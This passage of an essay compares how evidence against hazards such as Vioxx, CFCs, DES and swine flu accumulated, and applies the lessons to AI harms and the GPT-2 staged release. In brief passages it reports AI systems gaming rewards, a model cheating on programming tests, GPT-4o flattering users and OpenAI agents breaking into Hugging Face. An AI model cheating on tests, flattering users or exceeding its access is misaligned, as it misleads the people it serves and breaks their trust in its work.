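Companies also tend to recruit healthier patients than those who later take the drug, which made the Vioxx trials safer to run but much less able to detect the drug's heart risk. In the trials' control groups, the typical rate was 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year. Among Vioxx users in Tennessee's public insurance programme for people on low incomes, the rate of heart attacks and deaths from heart disease was eight times higher. To detect a doubling of the rate, researchers would need about 16,000 people in each group at the trial rate,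 compared with about 2,000 at the Tennessee rate.

A few cases can show that a drug causes a disease if the disease is normally rare. Suppose 10,000 people take a drug, and a certain cancer normally affects one person in a million each year. Doctors would expect 0.01 cases in a year, and the probability of seeing three or more by chance is about one in six million. But if doctors expected 50 heart attacks in the same group, three extra could easily be chance. Rarity is why a handful of patients was enough to show that the hormone DES caused a very rare cancer in young women, and why Widukind Lenz could trace limb defects to thalidomide by questioning mothers.

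### What routine records might have shown

Drug regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, and this system failed almost completely with Vioxx. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's international collection of these reports. They found no report attributing a heart attack to Vioxx until late 2003, and no statistical signal until the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. The collection eventually held 2,422 such reports, 93% of them about heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal. Doctors and patients began to suspect the drug after the publicity, some of them encouraged by lawyers.

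Medical records are kept whether or not anyone suspects a drug of causing harm. In records covering 30 million Europeans, Patadia and colleagues found that by the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were 4.5 times as common during Vioxx use. However, the method did not adjust for other differences between users and non-users, and the ratio later fell to about two. *The Tell-Tale Heart*, a study of two Boston hospitals, found that heart attack admissions were unusually high by January 2000 and returned to normal within a month of Vioxx's withdrawal. This pattern suggests that Vioxx played a part, but many other things affect admissions at two hospitals.

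*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) analysed British family doctors' records in two ways. The first compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar Vioxx users who had not, and found a signal three years after launch. The second compared each patient's Vioxx use just before the event with the same patient's earlier use, and found a signal after two years. The second method removes differences between people, but it can make a drug look dangerous because its use is growing, since patients are more likely to be taking any new drug this year than last. Over the whole period, the first method gave an 18% increase in risk and the second an 83% increase.

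The evidence therefore crossed the usual statistical thresholds on these dates:

| Evidence | When it first counted against Vioxx |
|---|---|
| Trials against any comparison drug (Jüni's team) | During 2000 |
| European medical records (Patadia and colleagues) | Third quarter of 2000 |
| British medical records (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | May 2001 or May 2002, depending on the method |
| Placebo trials, including unpublished ones (Ross's team) | June 2001 |
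| The APPROVe placebo trial (accepted by Merck) | September 2004 |
| Voluntary reports (Patadia and colleagues) | Last quarter of 2004 |

All the researchers who searched medical records knew which drug and which illness to look for. Someone monitoring every new drug in 2000 would have had to check thousands of drug-illness pairs and would have found many false signals. The United States has since built a system for this kind of monitoring, called Sentinel. Healy (2025), in *Drug safety*, quotes a 2015 review that found Sentinel had not yet been the main source for identifying any new drug risk that led to major regulatory action. This suggests the studies of old records overstate how easily anyone could have caught the problem at the time.

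### What the same test would need for AI

To determine in this way when the evidence against an AI system became sufficient, researchers would need a stable product, a record of who used it, a comparison group and an agreed outcome. In 2026 these exist only in part, and mostly inside AI companies.

The product is the least stable of the four. Developers number their models, but OpenAI released new ones every few weeks in the autumn of 2026, and companies also change the instructions and tools around a model without renaming it. Popular chatbots have so many users that sample size is rarely a problem, even over a few weeks, but slow effects are harder to detect. According to Merck, the extra risk in APPROVe appeared only after 18 months of use. If a chatbot affected its users' mental health equally slowly, most of them would have used several models by the time the effect appeared, and researchers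 would have to study the whole series as one product.

AI companies' logs record who used which model, when and for how long, whereas a prescription doesn't show whether the patient took the pills. But the logs seldom show what happened to users afterwards, and hospital records seldom mention chatbots. Combining the two would require access to very private conversations. Companies can also create comparison groups more easily than anyone else, because they can give a new version to a random share of users first. Outsiders mostly have to compare users with non-users, who differ in age, work and many other ways.

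Some harms already have clear outcomes to count, because hospitals and coroners record deaths and suicide attempts in standard ways. There is no similar standard for deciding when an AI system has deceived its developer or escaped control.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and major disruption of essential services. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Public collections of incidents include the AI Incident Database,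 run by a non-profit organisation, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both rely largely on news stories.

All of these resemble the voluntary reports on Vioxx. Somebody has to suspect the AI system before an incident enters the files, and the files don't show how many people used the system without harm. A rise in reports may therefore reflect more use or more publicity. These limits matter less when the harm is as distinctive as thalidomide's. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, a single report was enough, because computer records could show what the agents had done. Users also noticed within days that an April 2025 update had made the chatbot model GPT-4o flatter them excessively. But if an AI product doubled the rate of depression among its regular users, each case would look like ordinary depression, and neither law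 would reliably reveal the increase.

Some of this would be easy to fix. Doctors and coroners could ask which AI systems a person had used, as Lenz asked mothers about thalidomide by name. They would have to ask about everyone, not only the people they already suspected AI had harmed. Regulators could require developers to keep usage records by model version and let independent researchers link them to health data under strict privacy rules. Neither measure would help with a sudden catastrophe, because cumulative meta-analysis can detect a danger only after it has harmed enough people.

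## CFCs and DES, hazards nobody had named

Merck's research chief suspected that Vioxx harmed the heart as soon as the results of the first large trial came in. The companies that introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and the synthetic oestrogen diethylstilboestrol (DES) didn't suspect the harm their products would do, because nobody had yet thought of it. Their ignorance is a good defence for starting to use the products, but a much weaker one for some later decisions.

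### A safer refrigerant

In the 1920s refrigerators ran on gases that could catch fire, corrode metal or poison a household. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, whose team at General Motors had already developed leaded petrol, made CFCs to replace those gases for the company's Frigidaire division. He later demonstrated their safety to chemists by inhaling the gas and using it to blow out a candle. By 1938 the new refrigerant had 15% of the market, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, and by 1968 companies were selling 2.3 billion CFC-powered spray cans a year. CFCs were also used in foams, car air conditioners and solvents for cleaning electronics.

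Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, notes that scientists had confirmed the existence of the ozone layer by 1931 and its role in shielding life from ultraviolet light by 1934. Nobody connected CFCs to the ozone layer for the next forty years. Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, describes a 1969 conference in Heidelberg where a specialist listed 17 reactions among eight substances, all made of hydrogen and oxygen and none containing chlorine, and said that no other reactions were important in the stratosphere.

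In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock used a very sensitive detector he had invented to test air samples from a voyage between England and Antarctica. He found one of the main CFCs in every sample. The total in the atmosphere roughly equaled all that factories had ever made, so hardly any of it was breaking down. When Lovelock published his findings in 1973, nobody had yet conceived of a way these gases could do harm. Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* quotes his conclusion that their presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard".

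### The chemistry of the 1974 warning

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, heard about Lovelock's measurements in 1972 and wondered what became of the gas. He and Mario Molina, who joined him the following year, had little experience of atmospheric chemistry. They began with how the lower atmosphere usually gets rid of chemicals. Sunlight splits some molecules, rain dissolves others, and most compounds that contain hydrogen react with hydroxyl, a highly reactive fragment of a water molecule. None of these processes removes CFCs there because they are so inert, the same property that made them safe in a kitchen.

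They therefore drift in the air for decades, until some rise to about 30 kilometres. Most of the ozone is below them at that height, so it no longer protects them from the strongest ultraviolet light, which breaks off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). A loose oxygen atom then takes the captured atom from the chlorine, which frees the chlorine to react with more ozone. Rowland estimates that a chlorine atom destroys about a thousand ozone molecules on average before it reacts with methane and becomes hydrogen chloride. Another reaction can then release the chlorine to repeat the cycle.

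Molina and Rowland calculated that one of the two main CFCs would last 40 to 60 years in the atmosphere and the other 75 to 150. If emissions continued at the 1972 rate, the world would eventually lose at least 10% of its ozone. They also warned that any damage would keep growing for some time after it was noticed, because gas already released would still be rising toward the ozone layer.

In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that CFCs could destroy stratospheric ozone. Governments and manufacturers, who had not known of the hazard, now had a named substance, a mechanism and a predicted loss of ozone, although nobody had yet measured any damage.

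### Spray cans first

Lubkin's *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* reported in 1975 that environmentalists were demanding an immediate ban on CFCs, while manufacturers defended their products and called for more research, some of which they paid for. In September 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone but advised the government to postpone regulation. NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* shows that two federal agencies proposed restrictions on spray cans a month later. Johnson & Johnson stopped using CFCs in its aerosols in 1977.

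The American ban on CFC propellants began in October 1978. Sweden planned a ban for the following year, Canada relied on voluntary cuts, and the Netherlands required a label, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978). The European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production. Refrigerators and air conditioners everywhere continued to use CFCs. It was sensible to restrict aerosols first. A spray can releases all its gas and a hand pump can often replace it, whereas a refrigerator keeps most of its gas sealed inside and the older refrigerants were dangerous.

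The United States restricted the largest use of CFCs within about four years of 1974, on the basis of a theory. The European Environment Agency describes the years after 1974 as "regulatory neglect" that lasted until there was firm evidence of actual damage. This is unfair to the early US response but better describes what happened next. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it intended to freeze all CFC production, but it never did. The scientific case also seemed to be weakening. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16.5%, and by 1984 it had reduced its estimate to between 2% and 4%. An official who read the new estimate could reasonably have concluded that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

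In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their Halley station was falling sharply every spring. NASA scientists confirmed the next year that this ozone hole covered the whole continent and that its lowest readings had dropped by 40% between 1975 and 1984. According to the European Environment Agency's 2001 account, a satellite had detected the loss earlier, but scientists set the results aside as suspect. The climate science blog RealClimate gives a more favourable version, in which the satellite team trusted its readings by December 1984 and had submitted them to a conference before Farman's paper appeared.

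The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), the main commitment was to halve production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. Later revisions banned their manufacture. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, called the treaty "an application of the precautionary principle" (United Nations Environment Programme, 2019). His description fits the 1978 ban on CFCs in spray cans better, because by 1987 the delegates knew that a hole had opened in the ozone layer.

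The first national ban therefore took about four years and the treaty thirteen, compared with a century for asbestos. But the damage will last much longer than the delay. *Renewed and emerging concerns over the production and emission of ozone-depleting substances* (2020) gives 2050 to 2060 as the likely period for the ozone layer to return to its earlier state.

### A drug that did not work

British chemists first made DES in 1938, and in the 1940s doctors began prescribing it to pregnant women, believing it prevented miscarriage. In 1953 researchers at the University of Chicago published a trial in which about 1,600 pregnant women took either DES or a placebo. DES did not reduce miscarriages. Regulators took no action, companies kept marketing the drug, and doctors gave it up only gradually. According to the European Environment Agency, the trial data also showed that DES was harmful, but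 people seem not to have realised this at the time. A fair judgement of doctors in the 1950s should therefore rest on the finding of no benefit, which they could have read, and not on the harm.

In April 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight patients aged 15 to 22 who had vaginal cancer, which is extremely rare in young women. Seven of the eight mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. If DES were unrelated to the cancer, the chance of all seven exposed mothers being among those eight would be about one in two million. That November the FDA told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women, but some other countries took up to a decade longer.

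Gee's 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency lists DES among the hazards for which a few rare cases led to prompt action. The American response was prompt when measured from Herbst's paper, but it came 18 years after the trial.

Nobody could have discovered the cancer in 1953, when the oldest exposed daughters were still children. Even a trial that followed every mother for life would have missed it, because it was the daughters who developed it.

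### What people can be blamed for when they do not know

It makes no sense to blame Midgley for the ozone hole, or a doctor who prescribed DES in 1948 for a cancer that appeared more than twenty years later. But a decision can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the harm that follows. An unknown risk may be worth taking for a drug that prevents miscarriages, but not for one that does nothing, and doctors already knew that drugs could have unexpected effects. Prescribing DES in 1960 would have been just as unjustified if all the daughters had stayed healthy, so criticizing it doesn't require hindsight.

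Doctors had some excuse at first. Earlier reports, which lacked proper comparison groups, had been favourable, and one trial could not settle the question for every kind of patient. They could reasonably have waited for a second trial, but not for 18 years. DES is also a much better argument than thalidomide for the 1962 rule that companies must prove their drugs work. American doctors still gave DES to pregnant women for nine years after the rule became law, because the FDA was slow to apply the new standard to drugs already on sale.

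CFCs were useful, but the European Environment Agency points to three warning signs that were visible without any knowledge of ozone chemistry: the chemicals were new to nature, did not break down, and would spread around the world. Anyone could have worked out from these signs that any problem CFCs caused would take many years to go away.

That is true, but the signs indicate how long a problem would last, and are only weak evidence of whether there will be one. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 new chemicals do serious environmental harm, and that 16 of those 20 persist and spread, as do 100 of the 980 harmless ones. A government that banned every chemical with these signs would stop 16 harmful products and 100 harmless ones. These figures are invented, and the agency's case studies can't supply real ones, because its editors chose hazards that had already proved harmful. The signs can also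 miss a hazard. DES was new, but the daughters' cancers came from a drug their mothers had taken, not from a chemical that had built up in the environment.

In hindsight, the warning signs also look older than they were; they were much stronger by the 1960s than at the beginning. Chemists knew in 1930 that CFCs were stable, but a few thousand sealed refrigerators released very little gas. The gas later spread widely, mainly through spray cans, and until Lovelock measured it, nobody knew that nearly all of it was still in the air.

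Companies that were releasing a very stable gas from billions of cans had good reason to find out where it went. To their credit, nineteen of them set up a panel in 1972 to study its ecological effects, but that was more than forty years after the gas was invented. Rowland's study needed one junior researcher and some money moved from an existing grant, so the industry could easily have paid for something similar ten years earlier. Such a study might still have found nothing, given that the experts of 1969 left chlorine out of their calculations. It is fair to criticise the companies for starting late, but much harder to show that an earlier study would have saved the ozone layer.

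Gee partly answers the objection about harmless novelties by adding other tests, including whether there are alternatives. Gee also quotes the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who argued in 1965 that slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, but that making people give up cigarettes or change their heating fuel would require very strong evidence. By that standard, much less evidence was needed to restrict a persistent gas in deodorants than in hospital refrigerators.

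### AI harms that were named in advance

AI developers have less claim to ignorance than the makers of CFCs had. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers including several at Google and OpenAI, gave the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so might switch off its own vision. Nine years later, OpenAI researchers reported that one of their models had cheated on programming tasks in a similar way. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These executives were endorsing a warning about their own products, whereas CFC manufacturers had disputed one from outside their industry. A company that fails to test for a danger its own chief executive has described can't say that nobody had thought of it.

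However, naming a harm does not establish how likely it is. Molina and Rowland identified the gas, the reactions, the altitude and the approximate ozone loss, and other scientists could check each step. The warning about the cleaning robot was specific enough for researchers to recognise the behaviour later. The 2023 statement was one sentence with no mechanism, date or probability. Some researchers have proposed detailed routes to such a catastrophe, but they still disagree widely about how probable it is. Evidence that a model cheats on programming tests supports one step in some of those arguments but does not settle the other steps.

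Naming hazards early also creates a new problem for anyone who later judges AI companies. Researchers have described so many possible harms that, after almost any disaster, a critic will be able to find a paper that predicted it. The critic should check how specific the prediction was and whether developers could have learned from it what to do differently. A paper that listed fifty dangers without ranking them would not have helped a company much, even if one of them came true.

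Developers may also prepare for a harm someone has predicted and meet a different one. Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs destroy ozone, but they expected a gradual loss concentrated high in the stratosphere. The hole opened lower down, over Antarctica, in spring, and was far worse than anyone had predicted. It depended on reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which their calculations had not included. In 1975 Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed that CFCs were also powerful greenhouse gases, a second serious hazard that the 1974 paper had not mentioned. Tests built around predicted AI failures could similarly miss the ones nobody predicted. Farman's team found the hole because the Halley station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs.

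The European Environment Agency's warning signs do little to distinguish dangerous AI models from safe ones, because almost every popular model is new and spreads around the world within days. The question doctors should have asked about DES, whether it worked, is more useful because people can ask it about each use of a model separately. If a school finds that an AI tutor does not improve its pupils' work, it has good reason to stop using the tutor, even if nobody has thought of a way it could harm them.

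## False alarms and the warnings that histories leave out

After almost any disaster, a historian who searches the files can find somebody who warned of it. Suppose that scientists raise alarms about 200 products, that 20 of the alarms prove right, and that no other product causes a disaster. A historian who starts from the 20 disasters will find a warning before each one, but an official who received all 200 warnings would have seen nine in ten prove wrong. The historian cannot learn what share of warnings prove right by studying only disasters, however many there are.

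This selection problem is separate from hindsight bias. It comes from the choice of cases, so a historian who judged every case perfectly would still face it.

Opponents of regulation often choose false alarms rather than disasters as their examples. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmakers should leave AI mostly to existing general law, and supports this with a history of panics over the printing press, magazines, elevators and video games. Whether people seem to worry too much or too little depends on whether one collects panics or disasters.

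### Starting from the warnings

A few researchers have started with warnings and checked whether they proved valid. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public alarms about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless, an earlier researcher, had listed. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the alarms proved valid and 13 did not.

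Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished true alarms from false ones at the time. Alarms that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those that began with a government official or a campaign group. Alarms were also true more often when the news was not already full of other health scares. The amount of press coverage made no difference. But Mazur already knew how each case had ended, so these signs need testing on new alarms. The signs would also have counted against Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, because she wrote as a journalist and soon after a false scare over cranberries.

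Doctors' reports of side effects give a larger sample. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, searched the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals and found 47 first reports of suspected drug reactions, each based on a few patients. Of these, 28 were convincing when they appeared, for instance because the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. The other 19 needed checking, and eighteen years later researchers had confirmed only seven of them.

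The remaining 12 were not all false. Eight concerned rare disorders, mostly of the blood, that nobody had since reported in print with the same drug. Four concerned common problems, such as hair loss in women on the contraceptive pill, which only a large study could have linked to a drug. One of the seven confirmed reports linked the pill to heart attacks. Researchers took seven years to verify it, and doctors generally accepted it only after 13 years. An official who dismissed every unconvincing report would have been right most of the time but would have missed the heart attack risk.

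More recent American figures show how often regulators act on such signals, but not how often the signals are right. Meera Dhodapkar of Yale and colleagues counted 603 possible safety problems that the FDA had identified from side-effect reports between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021, the agency had settled 68.5% of them and had taken regulatory action on 78% of those (Physician's Weekly, 2022). But *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions* (Schneider, 2022) reports that published studies supported only about a third of the actions the team checked. The FDA may have had good evidence that it did not publish, or it may have restricted some drugs needlessly.

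In these samples, between a third and three quarters of warnings proved right, far more than the one in ten in the invented example. However, the samples include only warnings that had already persuaded a journal editor or become a public controversy, and nobody has counted the letters that editors rejected.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The best-known attempt to count false positives is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases in which somebody had accused regulators of overreacting.

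They accepted a case as a false positive only if it passed two tests. A regulator had to have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Ordering more research did not count. Later evidence also had to show with at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67% to 95%, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. To decide, they relied first on international scientific panels, then on national ones, and on individual studies where no panel had reported. Their list divides as follows:

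| Category | Cases | Reason for the classification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Evidence uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered one danger and left out others | Nuclear power |
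| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Passed both tests | Saccharin |

The most serious of the four false positives was the American swine flu programme. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. According to one theory, major epidemics came every eleven years, so the next was due in 1977. According to another, deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years. Every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, and said he thought it right to "gamble on the side of caution".

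About 40 million people had received the vaccine when health officials suspended the programme in December. The officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was at least five times as common in vaccinated people as in others. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter, even in countries that had not vaccinated anyone, so the programme cannot be the reason there was no epidemic.

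In 1977 the United States required a warning label on products containing saccharin because the sweetener had given rats bladder cancer. Scientists later concluded that the process that caused the rats' cancers does not occur in people, and the government dropped the requirement.

Regulators were wrong to withhold approval of food irradiation, which kills insects and bacteria. The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It then approved no new uses until the 1980s, although the World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that food treated at the usual doses was safe. American officials later estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be more than twice the costs. Hansen and Tickner reply that better hygiene could prevent much of the food poisoning that irradiation would prevent.

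In the last case, the US Department of Agriculture decided in 1971 that the country should plant extra corn because it expected the return of Southern corn leaf blight, which had ruined much of the previous year's crop. The blight did return but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent precaution. They do not accuse the officials involved of carelessness. Nobody in 1977 could have known that saccharin's effect was specific to rats, and Hansen and Tickner write that even with hindsight, the swine flu vaccination was not obviously the wrong decision.

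### What the four cases can and cannot show

Hansen and Tickner examined 88 complaints about precaution, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation, and showed that such complaints seldom meet a strict standard. Their figure of four in 88 is not an error rate for precaution. Calculating that rate would require a list of all precautionary regulations, including the many that nobody ever complained about. Only two of the four cases, saccharin and irradiation, concern limits on a product. The other two were emergency measures against natural diseases.

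The study is also a poor guide to how reliable warnings are, because it doesn't count false alarms that no regulator acted on. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested, from a study of 12 children, that the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no connection, but many British parents had meanwhile refused the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner class this as an unregulated alarm, because health agencies went on recommending vaccination. That classification is correct for studying whether regulators overreact, but for someone deciding how far to trust warnings, the case is one of the clearest false alarms on the list.

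Requiring high confidence excludes many more cases. Hansen and Tickner rightly point out that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety, but safety is extremely hard to prove. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. A case can therefore remain undecided indefinitely even if the suspected hazard does not exist, and 32 of the 88 cases are undecided.

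Excluding the undecided cases, the trade-offs and the narrow definitions leaves 28 real risks and four false positives, so 12.5% of the settled cases were false alarms. If all eleven unregulated alarms were also false, the share rises to 35%. Some of them may have been partly true, so the real figure probably lies in between. It would apply only to alarms that critics had picked out as exaggerated.

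In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) responded to an earlier version of the study and objected to how its authors had identified real risks. They had sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. Cox argued that these criteria could count even a nonexistent risk as real. If so, they required strong evidence to call an alarm false but accepted weak evidence to call it true.

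The Scientific Alliance, a Cambridge-based group, made a more political attack in a commentary that Cambridge Network published. It objected that an issue environmentalists were campaigning on could not count as a false positive until a regulator had acted, and that the confidence levels were the authors' own judgement. Both points are fair. The commentary also complained that the vaccine scare was listed as undecided, which was a mistake.

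Part of the disagreement is about what to call a false alarm. One such list, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, includes very small but real risks that campaigners had exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner would count these as real risks. Their critics would say that a government that spends a fortune on a tiny risk has made the same kind of mistake as one that acts on an imaginary risk.

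Hansen and Tickner attribute the long list of warnings wrongly called false alarms to industries that manufacture doubt. Leaked documents show that companies recruited reputable scientists to dismiss any risk linked to their products, whether or not the risk was real. The makers of leaded petrol did much the same. This helps to explain why acid rain and passive smoking appear on a list of supposed false alarms. It does not settle any of the 32 undecided cases, because a company may also pay someone to deny a danger that does not exist.

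Hansen and Tickner also offer a second explanation for the small number of false positives, which weakens their conclusion. Regulators already try hard to avoid false positives, because courts can overturn their decisions, industries fight them and new rules take years to write. If regulators act only on strong evidence, they will make few such mistakes. The record then cannot show how many they would make if they acted sooner, as the two advise.

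### Bendectin

Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, is also on the list of 88 as an unregulated alarm. In the 1970s doctors prescribed it in 10% to 30% of American pregnancies, and about 30 million women took it in all. Brent (1995), in *Bendectin*, calculates that at normal rates about 10,000 of their babies would have had limb defects and 240,000 heart defects, even if the drug was harmless. Thousands of mothers therefore had a child with a defect like those thalidomide caused, and remembered taking a pill for morning sickness.

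Many of them sued, and the manufacturer stopped selling Bendectin in 1983. So many women had been taking the drug that if it had been causing birth defects, those defects should then have become less common. The rate of limb defects did not fall. A later combined analysis of 27 studies found that babies exposed in the first three months of pregnancy had 0.95 times the usual risk of a malformation, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.04.

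A harmless drug can appear to cause birth defects if researchers check for enough of them. Researchers in California followed 31,564 newborns and found no overall increase in malformations among those whose mothers had taken Bendectin. When they checked 58 types of defect separately, three were significantly more common in the exposed babies, including one that was more than five times as common. But with a 5% chance of error in each comparison, 58 comparisons should produce about three false positives. A lawyer who quoted only those three results would have seemed to have strong evidence against the drug.

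The two doctors who had identified the danger of thalidomide testified on opposite sides, Widukind Lenz for the defence and William McBride for the families. McBride also published experiments in which animals given very large doses had malformed young. *'Thalidomide doctor' guilty of medical fraud* (Milliken, 1993) reported that in February 1993 an Australian tribunal found he had misrepresented results of his research on one of the disputed drug's ingredients. Someone who was right about one hazard deserves a hearing about the next, but the new claim also needs good evidence.

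Brent was an expert witness for the defence in four Bendectin cases, but his argument does not depend much on trusting him, because other researchers collected the data and several teams reached the same result.

The Bendectin case also weakens the claim that society can quickly correct a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner expect people to soon notice needless regulation, but no government had banned Bendectin, so there was no ban to lift. Good evidence of its safety did not bring it back, because a company that resumed sales would have faced more lawsuits. The FDA did not approve a pill with the same active ingredients until 2013, thirty years after Bendectin left the market.

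### When a needless precaution was still right

Under Learned Hand's rule, which the flood experiment used, a precaution that costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20 is worth taking if the hazard's probability is above 1/20, or 5%. A government that acts on many separate warnings, each with a probability just above 5%, will find that about 19 in 20 were false. The losses it averts will still slightly exceed what it spends, because each real hazard would have cost as much as 20 precautions. If each warning has a 10% probability, acting on 100 of them costs 100 units and averts ten losses totalling 200. The policy saves 100 units overall, even though 90 of the precautions look needless afterwards.

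This calculation undermines both sides' usual arguments about false positives. Critics can't show that a regulator is too cautious just by listing false alarms, because a sensible regulator would have many. Hansen and Tickner also can't reassure anyone by showing that there have been few. If precaution often does little harm compared with the harm it could prevent, a low number suggests that regulators have been waiting for too much evidence, which would support Hansen and Tickner's position better than the argument they make.

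It also conflicts with Venning's view that reports of which about two thirds might be false could not be a logical basis for any regulatory action. Seven of those 19 reports, or 37%, proved right. That rate is far higher than needed to justify a small step, such as telling doctors about possible heart attacks or funding a study, though it may be too low to justify banning a useful drug.

This calculation can be done with real figures for swine flu. The 1968 influenza epidemic cost the United States an estimated $3.9 billion, and Ford's vaccination programme was expected to cost $135 million. If vaccination could have averted the whole of a similar loss, the programme was worth the money at any probability of an epidemic above about 3.5%. If it could have averted only half, the threshold was about 7%. Lawsuits and compensation later raised the cost to something like $220 million, which would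 lift these thresholds to roughly 6% and 11%. Officials had good reason to think the probability was above these thresholds, since every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic.

But the sum compares vaccination only with doing nothing. A member of the advisory committee suggested a third option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the disease began to spread. That would have spared people the side effects in a year without an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea, although a few members considered it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. They had some reason to worry, because in 1957 doctors had used only about a quarter of the available doses before the main outbreaks. Still, the programme's real weakness was that nobody carefully compared storing the vaccine with giving it immediately, and officials could have seen that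 in March 1976 without knowing how the winter would end.

The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. If someone claims that a loss would be a million times as large as the cost of preventing it, a one-in-a-million chance of that loss is enough to justify acting, and almost any frightening story could meet that test. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have also pointed out that caution protects people only if it doesn't use up resources they need for something else and if removing the suspected hazard doesn't create serious new risks. A ban on nitrites in bacon might have prevented some cancers but caused deaths from botulism.

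### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue text in convincing English. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce misleading news, spam and propaganda. It published the smallest version and released three larger ones over the next nine months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the intervals gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large AI models, adds that OpenAI hoped to give society time to adapt.

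OpenAI worked with outside researchers during those months. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of text from the full 1.5-billion-parameter model at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. In November 2019, OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

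Many people now remember the GPT-2 warning as a false alarm, with good reason. The full model was hardly more convincing than the one already available, and other organisations had published larger models by then. No wave of GPT-2 propaganda has come to light since, which is better evidence than OpenAI's statement in November because the public had only had the smaller versions until then. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had used a staged release for a similar model.

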